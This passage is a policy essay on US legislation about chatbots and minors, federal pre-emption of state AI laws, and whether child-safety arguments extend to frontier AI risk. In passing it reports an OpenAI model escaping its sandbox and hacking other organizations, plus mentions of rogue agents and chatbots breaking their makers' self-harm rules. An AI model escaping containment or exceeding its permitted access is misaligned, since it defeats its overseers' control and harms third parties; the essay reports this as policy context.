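The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). He studied the British reaction to seaside scuffles between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, in 1964. Newspapers exaggerated the violence, and police and magistrates then cracked down on a threat that was largely the newspapers' creation. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later proposed five signs of a moral panic:

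1. Concern about a group or its behaviour rises.
2. People become hostile to those they hold responsible.
3. There is wide agreement that the threat is real.
4. The reaction is out of proportion to the harm.
5. The alarm rises and fades suddenly.

The psychologist Amy Orben applied a similar idea to technology in 2020. In her account, people worry about a new technology, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch, as though nobody had studied the previous technology. By the time they have good evidence, the public has moved on to the next invention. One of her examples is a 1941 study that classified more than half of the children it examined as severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film.

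The campaign against comic books is a close American precedent. In 1954 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the same committee that later heard parents testify about chatbots, held televised hearings on whether crime and horror comics made children delinquent. Publishers adopted a strict content code within months, and Congress passed no law. In 2012 the researcher Carol Tilley reported that Fredric Wertham, the psychiatrist who led the campaign, had misrepresented his own cases.

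Critics of the chatbot bills make a similar charge. Ambrose writes that "every wave of new technology triggers a legislative reflex" to protect children. The first three of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's signs are easy to find in the chatbot debate, and it's too early to judge the fifth. The argument depends on the fourth, disproportion. To show it, a critic has to know roughly how large the harm is, and nobody yet knows how many minors chatbots have hurt. Proportion also depends on the remedy. Keeping every teenager off ChatGPT would need much stronger evidence than a break reminder every three hours, which is a mild response even to a small risk.

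Cohen wrote in a later edition that calling something a moral panic doesn't mean the problem is imaginary, only that people have exaggerated it. Ambrose concedes that recent suicides and shootings show "a clear need" for effective chatbot rules. The comics hearings relied on bad evidence about a product that was probably harmless, whereas the chatbot hearing relied on chat logs and on tests that other researchers can repeat. Moral-panic theory may explain why legislators acted before the research was ready, but it can't show that they were wrong to act.

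### Children and guns

Children's deaths do not reliably lead to new laws. The United States does not have strict gun control, even though guns became the leading cause of death for Americans aged 1 to 19 in 2020. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The victims were young and blameless, newspapers printed their names and photographs, and their parents lobbied senators in person. Four months later the Senate rejected background checks for sales at gun shows and online.

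In *Social movements as catalysts for policy change*, Nathanson (1999) compared the campaigns against smoking and guns. She concluded that health movements succeed when the public, as well as scientists, finds the threat credible, when many kinds of organizations join in, and when a political opening coincides with a weakness in the opponent.

The gun-control movement had a credible threat in 2013, but it faced a large, disciplined organization of gun owners, many of whom voted on this issue above all others. Its opponents could also answer the charge that gun makers caused children's deaths by pointing to the killer's choice to shoot. AI companies have money and lobbyists, but no comparable group of customers who will vote against a senator for restricting companion chatbots.

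It also matters whom the remedy burdens.

| Federal proposal | Who would bear most of the burden | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette price increase in the McCain bill, 1998 | Adult smokers | Failed in the Senate, with 57 of the 60 votes it needed |
| Background checks at gun shows and online, 2013 | Adult gun buyers and sellers | Failed in the Senate, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed |
| Tobacco purchase age of 21, 2019 | People aged 18 to 20 | Became law |
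| Purchase age of 21 for semi-automatic rifles, 2022 | People aged 18 to 20 | Passed the House only |
| Extra checks on gun buyers under 21, 2022 | People aged 18 to 20 | Became law |

Measures that affect adults of every age did worst. The two gun proposals of 2022 followed the killing of 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The higher age for buying rifles was part of a package called the "Protecting Our Kids Act" (Congressional Record, 2022). Despite that title, the committee split 25–19 on the package (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, *H.R. 7910, the "Protecting Our Kids Act"*), and Massie was among the members who tried to amend it. The Senate never passed the package. It agreed instead to a narrower bill that included the extra checks, and President Biden signed that bill a month after the shooting.

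Five proposals are too few to establish a rule. The failure of the rifle age limit shows that organized opponents can stop a measure even when it affects only young adults. Altria and Juul supported the tobacco age limit, while the National Rifle Association opposed both gun proposals.

### Fast hearings, slow statutes

One committee chairman can call a hearing, and one member can introduce a bill. In most states a single party controls both legislative chambers and the governorship, so it can pass a law without the other party's help. A federal statute usually needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

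Gun legislation differs in the same way. New York tightened its gun laws within five weeks of Sandy Hook, while Congress did nothing comparable for almost ten years. Shocking deaths can also lead legislators to consider more bills without making stricter laws more likely. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found in 2020 that a mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in a state's legislature by about 15% over the following year. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, it increased the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions by about 75%. Where Democrats controlled it, there was no clear effect on the number of laws that tightened them.

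Congress can also move quickly when the companies that must comply don't resist. Meta and Snap supported the Take It Down Act, and President Trump signed it in May 2025, less than a year after its introduction. The GUARD Act is harder to pass because its age checks would burden every adult who wanted a companion chatbot, not just children.

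## Child safety in the fight over federal pre-emption of state AI laws

Because Congress is slow, most chatbot regulation falls to the states, but federal law can override state law. This is called pre-emption, and it helped cigarette companies defeat Massachusetts's outdoor-advertising ban in *Lorillard*. Since 2025 the White House and several large technology companies have wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Early proposals threatened both chatbot laws for minors and laws on frontier models, so the dispute is a good test of whether concern for children protects other AI laws too.

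### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. In June Senator Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee released a version that would have restricted only states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that states would have no real choice, because the commerce secretary could withhold a state's other broadband money until it accepted the new grant.

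Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority, and two of Trump's technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counts nearly 100 state AI laws at stake. Few of them dealt with companion chatbots, and California had not yet enacted SB 53, its law on frontier models.

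On 29 June Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who co-wrote the Kids Online Safety Act. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted "generally applicable" state laws, naming child online safety and child sexual abuse material among the examples. But to qualify, a law had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

Those two conditions could have removed much of the protection. A ban on child sexual abuse images applies to anyone who makes them, whether with a camera or a computer, so it is generally applicable. Minnesota legislators were considering a bill to keep minors off recreational companion chatbots. That bill would probably have failed both conditions, because it applied only to AI and its whole purpose was to burden the companies that offered them.

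A coalition of more than 130 organizations made this argument the next day, writing that many recent laws "burden AI systems by design". The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* reproduces the statement. Common Sense Media said the new wording was intended to undo the states' progress in protecting children. Design It For Us, a youth group, warned that it could block justice for young people already harmed. The committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists chatbot bills in New York, Minnesota and North Carolina that Cantwell thought the moratorium would stop. It also lists lawsuits against Meta, TikTok and Snapchat, because the burden test covered court-made law as well as statutes. Character.AI might have tried to use that test against Megan Garcia's lawsuit.

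Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night, 30 June, saying its wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, with Cantwell, Susan Collins and Edward Markey as co-sponsors. At 4:24 the next morning, the Senate Press Gallery (2025) recorded a vote of 99 to 1 for the amendment, with even Cruz in favour and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

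### How much children had to do with the vote

The margin of the 4 a.m. vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because senators who liked it gained nothing by defending it once the deal had collapsed. Cruz said on the floor that the compromise would have passed "easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*.

Cruz may have been too confident. If all 47 Senate Democrats, counting the independents who caucus with them, had joined Collins in voting to strike the compromise, they would have needed three more Republicans. Axios (2025) reports that some Republicans objected because they valued their states' existing AI laws and worried about losing broadband grants, but nobody can know whether three of them would have defied their party's negotiators.

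Child safety was only one of several concerns. Dockworkers feared automation, road-safety advocates wanted states to keep control of driverless cars, and Cantwell warned about robocalls. Senator Blackburn's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025) named children, creators and conservatives as the groups that states were protecting, and gave a Tennessee law on musicians' voices as its first example. It also noted that 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had spoken out against the moratorium.

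Still, the child-safety argument seems to have mattered more than the others at the decisive moment. The compromise depended on Blackburn's reputation as a defender of children online, and the children's groups rejected it within a day. Without that reputation behind it, Cruz had no obvious way to win support for a five-year pause on state AI laws that benefited technology companies.

### The order of December 2025

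Republicans tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order relied on lawsuits, money and a request to Congress.

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) argues that 50 different sets of rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband money. Trump also told two advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

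The order barred that recommendation from proposing to override lawful state AI laws on "child safety protections". It made similar exceptions for data-centre infrastructure and for states' own use of AI, but none for frontier safety.

The child-safety exception limits only what the advisers could recommend to Congress. The sections on lawsuits and broadband money contain no such exception. In principle, the Justice Department could therefore challenge California's chatbot law in court even if the advisers left it out of their recommendation.

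### What the White House asked Congress for

In December 2025, the exception to pre-emption covered state *AI laws* on child safety. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 20 March, instead asks Congress not to override states' "generally applicable laws protecting children", and gives the ban on child sexual abuse material as its example.

The phrase "generally applicable" had been the problem with the Cruz–Blackburn compromise. California's SB 243 applies only to companion chatbots, so it is not generally applicable in the ordinary sense. Elsewhere, the administration uses broader language, listing "particular laws to protect children" among the powers that states should keep. A court might or might not read that as covering laws like SB 243. The administration therefore wants Congress to leave child-safety laws standing, but it has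 not made clear that this includes the chatbot laws states have been passing.

The recommendations are much clearer on frontier models. The White House said states should not regulate AI development at all, because it crosses state lines and affects national security. It also wanted Congress to require features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation on AI services that minors are likely to use, while avoiding "open-ended liability".

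*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) relays an Axios report that in June the administration was negotiating with senators to block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age-verification requirement and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn was leading work on the text.

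This was less of a reversal than it looks, because Blackburn had said in 2025 that states needed to be free to act until Congress passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. She objected to overriding the states before Congress had protected children. But the Kids Online Safety Act is mainly a social-media bill, so a state could have lost a specific rule about chatbots and suicide in exchange for a general one about online platforms.

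### Two drafts aimed at frontier models

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

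Most chatbot laws would probably survive under that distinction. A requirement to remind users to take a break, for example, regulates a service that is already running. The limit on flattering children in California's 2026 bills is a harder case because a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and its lawyers could then argue that the state was regulating development. The word "specifically" would help the state, since the rule governs what reaches the child rather than how the company trains its model.

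The draft treats frontier laws very differently. A document from Trahan's office says that the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have to publish safety plans under federal law instead. The draft's definition of a catastrophic risk closely resembles the one in SB 53. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards, but states would lose the power to write stricter ones. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the bill would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

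In September, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (the senior Democrat in the talks) were working on another bill. It would impose new safety duties on developers and stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that one Senate aide gave the design of nuclear or biological weapons as an example of these risks.

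None of the reported terms would affect state laws on minors. The senators had published no text, and how much of California's SB 53 they would pre-empt depends on which risks they mean, because that law also covers models that escape their developer's control.

| Proposal | State laws on minors | State laws on frontier models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Exempt if general and not too burdensome for AI | Blocked for five years in states that took the money | Abandoned |
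| Executive order, December 2025 | Exempt from the request to Congress, but not from lawsuits | No exemption | In force, but cannot override a law by itself |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | General laws stand; chatbot laws unclear | Overridden | No statute |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Mostly stand, as rules on use | Overridden for three years and replaced by federal rules | Discussion draft |
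| Senate draft, September 2026 | Apparently untouched | Overridden for certain catastrophic risks | Stalled |

### After the midterm elections

By late September the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). As of early December, no committee appears to have voted on the bill.

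Democrats then won both chambers. From January they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Their Senate majority is four short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and Trump can veto whatever passes. A law overriding the states will therefore need support from both parties until at least 2029, unless one of them gains many more seats in 2028. A moratorium that puts nothing in place of state laws looks very unlikely. A federal standard that replaces state frontier laws is still possible, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, suggests that the new Congress could produce one without ending the patchwork of state rules.

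### Did child safety protect the other laws?

Concern for child safety may have saved every state AI law by defeating broad pre-emption. The July 2025 vote supports this view, since senators removed the whole moratorium, not just the parts that endangered children. California enacted SB 53 less than three months later, and New York's governor signed a frontier AI law that December.

But this protection depended on bad drafting. The children's groups rejected the compromise because its exemption for child-safety laws was unreliable. If Cruz had offered a reliable exemption for any state law that protects minors from AI, Blackburn would have had much less reason to leave, and Common Sense Media would have had a weaker complaint. A five-year block on frontier laws might well have passed with the votes of senators who cared about children and had never thought about SB 53.

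Later proposals mostly try to separate child safety laws from other state AI laws, which is evidence that exempting children made the other laws easier to override. The June offer went further and proposed children's legislation in exchange for pre-emption. The exception also seems to have influenced the states. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) credits it with clearing the way for chatbot laws in both Republican and Democratic states, while the threat of pre-emption discouraged other AI bills. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

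So far, though, exempting child safety laws has not led Congress to override any state AI law. The drafters also had a separate reason to target laws on frontier models. A company can send break reminders to teenagers in one state and not in the next, but it can't sensibly train a different frontier model for each state. The drafters might have drawn the same line even if nobody had mentioned children. Opponents could also still cite child safety against a draft that largely left state child safety laws alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group worried mainly about advanced AI, attacked the Obernolte–Trahan draft partly because states had already done far more on child safety than it would.

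The July vote is good evidence that child safety arguments can stop a crude moratorium, but not that they will protect SB 53 against a bill that leaves chatbot laws alone. Defenders of frontier AI laws will have to persuade legislators to keep those laws on their own merits against such a bill.

Child safety has also slowed the federal frontier bill by competing with it for time. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session on the Senate bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child-safety legislation. The delay kept the state frontier laws in place longer, but it also held up the federal safety rules meant to replace them.

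## Whether the charge carries over to frontier AI risk

Child-safety bills have competed with the frontier bill for the Senate's time, but some campaigners expect them to help it eventually. The physicist Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he would start with child safety because it is "so incredibly politically salient and winnable right now", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Once legislators had accepted that AI companies must show their products are safe, he said, they could extend the rule to models that might teach terrorists to make bioweapons or help overthrow a government.

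Tegmark thinks the second step follows naturally from the first. The history of tobacco gives some reason to doubt this, because rules meant to protect teenagers left cigarettes on sale to nearly every adult. At least four things might carry over from chatbots to frontier models, and each would need its own evidence.

| What might carry over | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Public distrust | People who read about chatbots harming children become more worried about frontier models than similar people who don't |
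| Political allies | Legislators and groups that came to AI through child safety go on to support frontier rules |
| Legal tools | Courts or legislatures apply the law used in the children's cases to large-scale harm |
| The moral judgement | The four claims of the child-harm charge are also true of frontier risk |

### Public distrust

Most American voters say they want rules for both children's chatbots and frontier models. In *Proceed with Caution*, a survey by the centre-left think tank Third Way, 83% of voters supported safety standards for chatbots that children use, and 84% supported them for the most powerful models. But more voters strongly supported the chatbot standards (70%) than the frontier ones (58%). Mild support, which a senator can more safely ignore, was twice as common for the frontier standards (26%, compared with 13%).

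Other polls find broad concern. In September 2026, 73% of respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

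The exact percentages depend on the wording. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by an advocacy group, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch, but support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question described it. The parties also differ more over AI in general than the votes on child-safety bills suggest. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious.

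A voter who dislikes technology companies would support both sets of rules anyway, so these polls don't show distrust spreading from one subject to the other. Some of the distrust also predates the best-known cases. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. Two months later, the Raines sued OpenAI and Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules.

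The same researchers found that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when chatbots and suicide were in the news. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. This suggests that the deaths made people curious about regulating AI but not about extinction. The evidence is crude, since someone worried about bioweapons would probably search for something else.

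Experiments can identify causes better than polls can. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest relevant ones, three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Hoes and Gilardi published their hypotheses beforehand. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks of AI.

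In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, participants who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance. There was no such drop in the next experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

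Hoes and Gilardi tested whether fear of one danger crowds out concern about another. Tegmark's plan instead depends on concern about a present harm increasing concern about a future one. Hoes and Gilardi also emphasize bias, misinformation and job losses as the immediate harms, not injuries to children.

Their result also leaves open whether one concern crowds out the other in institutions, through funding and regulators' attention, as the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Concern for children displaced concern about catastrophe when Senator Cruz cancelled a session on the frontier bill to work on child safety.

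In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18, and asked which message in each set would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and which would be least likely. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, while those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so campaigners can talk about catastrophe without mentioning extinction.

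The ranking shows which message appeals more, but not whether someone who signs a petition about children later cares about bioweapons. The researchers, who work for campaigning and policy organizations, hope that everyday concerns will create demand for broader controls on AI, but they did not test whether they do.

The closest thing to a test of whether the charge carries over is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), in which focus groups of conservatives and liberals used dials to rate a script as they listened. The script began with present problems, including harm to children, then turned to catastrophic risk. The research firm expected that agreement about the present problems would make the later warnings believable.

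It did not work well in the first round, in July, when the script backed up the warnings with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, in August, the firm could describe a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked other organizations, including the AI company Hugging Face. The incident persuaded both liberals and conservatives, and many were horrified.

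Harm to children was only one of five current problems in the script, the firm changed other passages between rounds, and focus groups are small. Still, the result is awkward for Tegmark's plan, because listeners who had already heard about harm to children needed evidence about the models themselves. They also supported the proposed rules on frontier models in the first round whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners may not need the charge about children to carry over.

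No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether the charge of harming children changes people's views on frontier AI risk. Researchers could do this cheaply by giving 1,000 people a news report about Adam Raine's death and 1,000 others a report on an unrelated subject, then asking both groups whether the government should test frontier models before release.

### Political allies

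Some of the same senators lead on both subjects.

| Frontier measure | Who leads it | Their part in the chatbot bills |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Lead sponsors of the GUARD Act |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Scott Wiener | Led neither of that year's two main chatbot bills |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Led none of the four main bills in Congress |
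| Senate draft, September 2026 | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Cruz is a lead sponsor of the CHATBOT Act |

Hawley and Blumenthal look like the best example of the charge carrying over to frontier AI risk. Their AI Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they take part. They introduced it on 29 September 2025, 13 days after the Senate hearing at which the parents testified.

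But they had proposed licences for the most capable models in September 2023, more than a year before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. SB 53 also followed a stricter frontier bill by Wiener, SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, two months before Garcia's lawsuit, and Governor Newsom vetoed. The main sponsors of frontier rules therefore did not need the children's cases to convince them. The overlap more likely exists because legislators who distrust large technology companies, or who sit on the committees that oversee them, work on both subjects.

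Advocacy groups are better evidence of new alliances. More than 40 organizations signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They include Parents RISE!, the Heat Initiative (a child-safety group) and the Institute for Family Studies, as well as Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence. One clause covers both causes, calling for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

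Signing a declaration takes little effort, however. A parents' group spending its own money or its members' time on a frontier bill would be stronger evidence. When Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies discussed federal proposals with NPR for *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), he singled out the GUARD Act, not a bill on frontier models.

Putting both causes into one bill may also create new opponents. Utah's HB 286 would have required AI developers to disclose their safety and child-protection plans. The White House called the bill "unfixable" and tried to stop it, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*. The administration's December 2025 order had made an exception for child-safety laws, so a bill limited to children would probably have been harder for the White House to oppose.

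### Legal tools

In March 2026 a father sued Google over his son's death. He alleged that the Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. Google replied that its models "generally perform well" in such difficult conversations but are not perfect, and that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline several times.

Because of the alleged plan, this case is closer to frontier risk than the Raines' suit. But it is a wrongful-death claim over one man, and nobody can collect damages for an attack that did not happen.

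If an attack had taken place, the people injured in it might also have been able to sue. American courts have let bystanders bring product liability claims against the makers of defective cars since the 1960s, and the Tumbler Ridge families are already suing OpenAI over a shooting, though not as users of ChatGPT. Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people of any age sue.

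Three practical problems grow with the size of the harm:

- **Somebody else's crime.** If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the developer will argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. The victims would have to show that the developer could have foreseen such a crime. A frontier company's own published risk assessments might help them do so.
- **Money.** Suppose a pathogen killed 100,000 people and courts awarded $10 million for each death. The total would be $1 trillion. Anthropic's initial valuation on the stock market was $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, but its shares would hardly keep their value after such a disaster. Most AI companies could pay only a tiny fraction.
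- **Timing.** Damages come after an injury. The prospect of paying them can make a company careful beforehand, but less so if the bill would exceed everything it owns.

A judge can also order a company to change its conduct before anyone else is hurt. Florida's attorney general is seeking an emergency order against OpenAI, which is the most direct attempt so far to use a consumer-protection case against frontier development. The outcome will be better evidence than any prediction of whether such a case can work. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report new suits against AI companies over loss of control.

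Tegmark told Axios that the chatbot cases could lead to tests for specific harms before a model's release. He admitted that these tests would be narrower than some people want, but thought they could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated."

A statute can deal with large-scale harm more directly. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that the Senate draft of September 2026 would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

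The frontier draft's duty resembles the one in the Kids Online Safety Act, since both require a company to prevent harm instead of paying for it afterwards. But Congress has not enacted a general duty of care toward minors online, so the frontier draft can't build on one. Congress could require companies to guard against biological attacks before it requires them to guard against foreseeable harm to minors.

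Democrats have also proposed separate measures for the two kinds of harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. On the same day, Senator Cantwell announced a framework for catastrophic risks.

### The moral judgement

Of the four claims in the child-harm charge, those about knowledge and profit fit frontier AI companies well, but those about young victims and injury don't.

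Children would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe. About one American in five is under 18, so a pathogen that killed people at random would kill many children. But the AI company would not have singled them out, and because nobody can identify the victims in advance, no parent can testify to a Senate committee about a child whom a future model might kill.

Age limits don't solve the problem either. Banning cigarette sales to 14-year-olds helps protect them from smoking, but banning them from using chatbots would not protect them from an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital. Secondhand smoke is the better tobacco precedent because it harmed bystanders, and accusers who speak for bystanders can defeat the personal-responsibility defence without invoking children.

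The claim of injury is even harder to make. AI systems have already broken into other organizations' servers, but no AI incident is known to have caused the deaths or damage that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. Tobacco's accusers could point to hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, and the parents have their children's chat logs. Accusers of frontier companies mostly have to argue from tests, smaller incidents and expert opinion.

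The evidence of knowledge, on the other hand, is unusually public. It took lawsuits to show what R.J. Reynolds knew, whereas the heads of frontier AI companies have publicly warned about their own products. They know of a risk, though, rather than an injury. Their openness also complicates the accusation because, unlike Reynolds, which hid its view of young smokers, a company that warns people can say it has been honest with them. That is a reasonable answer to an investor, but much less so to a stranger who never agreed to take the risk.

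The link between profit and harm also differs. Reynolds profited from the harm itself, because teenagers who became addicted kept buying cigarettes. A frontier AI company would earn nothing from a catastrophe and would probably be ruined by one, but it profits from capabilities that make a catastrophe possible, and from reaching them before its rivals. The charge is therefore recklessness, which a careful company could in principle rebut.

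### What neglect of children says about a company

The best argument that the charge carries over to frontier AI risk is that a company that neglects its present users can't be trusted with more powerful systems. One version of this argument is about the company's skill, and the other is about its character.

A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The story of AI might be this* argues that AI companies lack the skill to control their chatbots. The contributor says companies have hired many researchers and made public commitments, yet chatbots still encourage suicide and form sexual relationships with children. The contributor concludes that making AI reliably do what people want "is a hard, unsolved scientific problem". If the complaint in the Raine case is accurate, the case fits this view, because ChatGPT broke OpenAI's own rule on self-harm. The same gap between written rules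 and behaviour would be far more dangerous in a system that can break into computers.

The argument about character is that a company that ignored warnings about harm to teenagers in order to grow will ignore warnings about bioweapons for the same reason. The Raines allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's release to beat Google, and the same competitive pressure applies to every frontier model.

There are good objections to both versions:

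- **The companies differ.** Character.AI was nowhere near the frontier. A company could also bar every minor from its service and still build the most dangerous model in the world.
- **The incentives differ.** Neglecting one unhappy teenager may cost a company nothing for years, but an engineered pathogen could kill its own executives.
- **The repairs differ.** OpenAI's progress on conversations about suicide says little about whether its models would help with a weapon. A legislator might wrongly take better behaviour toward teenagers as a sign that the models are under control.
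- **The evidence could change.** Research on chatbots and minors is still thin. If later studies find that companions do little harm on average, people who linked the two causes may find that the public dismisses their warnings about catastrophe too.

These objections weaken the argument about skill less than the argument about character. The argument about skill doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, but it gives officials a good reason not to rely on companies' own assurances. A promise that Google broke is more direct evidence for that conclusion, and is a better guide for legislators to how Google handles frontier risk than a companion chatbot's conduct. The same contributor notes that Google and other companies promised in 2024 to give government safety institutes access to new models before release. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave Britain's institute access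 only once the model was public.

### Security concerns in 2026

Senators probably started drafting a frontier bill more out of concern for security than for children. NPR reported on 16 September that some members of Congress felt a new urgency about AI after a series of grim warnings from industry leaders. According to Stan, Cruz described the Senate bill as dealing with biological and nuclear threats. The bill's reported terms concern the most capable models and contain nothing about minors.

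The people NPR interviewed also kept the subjects apart, discussing child protection as a possible area of agreement rather than a reason to control frontier models. Speaker Mike Johnson's argument against a moratorium was also about security. He said the United States would lose its edge over China, and that companies wanting to slow down should do so themselves.

Security may persuade senators more than it persuades voters. National-security testing of the most capable models had the least support, at 59%, of the descriptions of AI oversight that the AI Policy Institute tested. Child safety could still help the frontier bill by making it popular to regulate AI companies in general. Showing that it did would require finding senators who supported the bill because of the chatbot cases, and no senator has publicly given that reason.

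In the state lawsuits, evidence about frontier models seems to have strengthened the older charge of harm to children, rather than the other way around. Florida's attorney general brought up the hacking incidents almost four months after suing OpenAI, partly to get minors barred from ChatGPT. The eight states also added rogue agents to complaints that focus on deception and children.

Security concerns have not yet produced a federal statute either. In late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026).

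### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its charges against the company don't mention children. The statement says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that the company has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its own pledges. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

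Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the signers as a rare coalition. The organizers' specific complaints, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, are that Anthropic:

- presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage
- dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February
- lobbied to weaken AI safety bills

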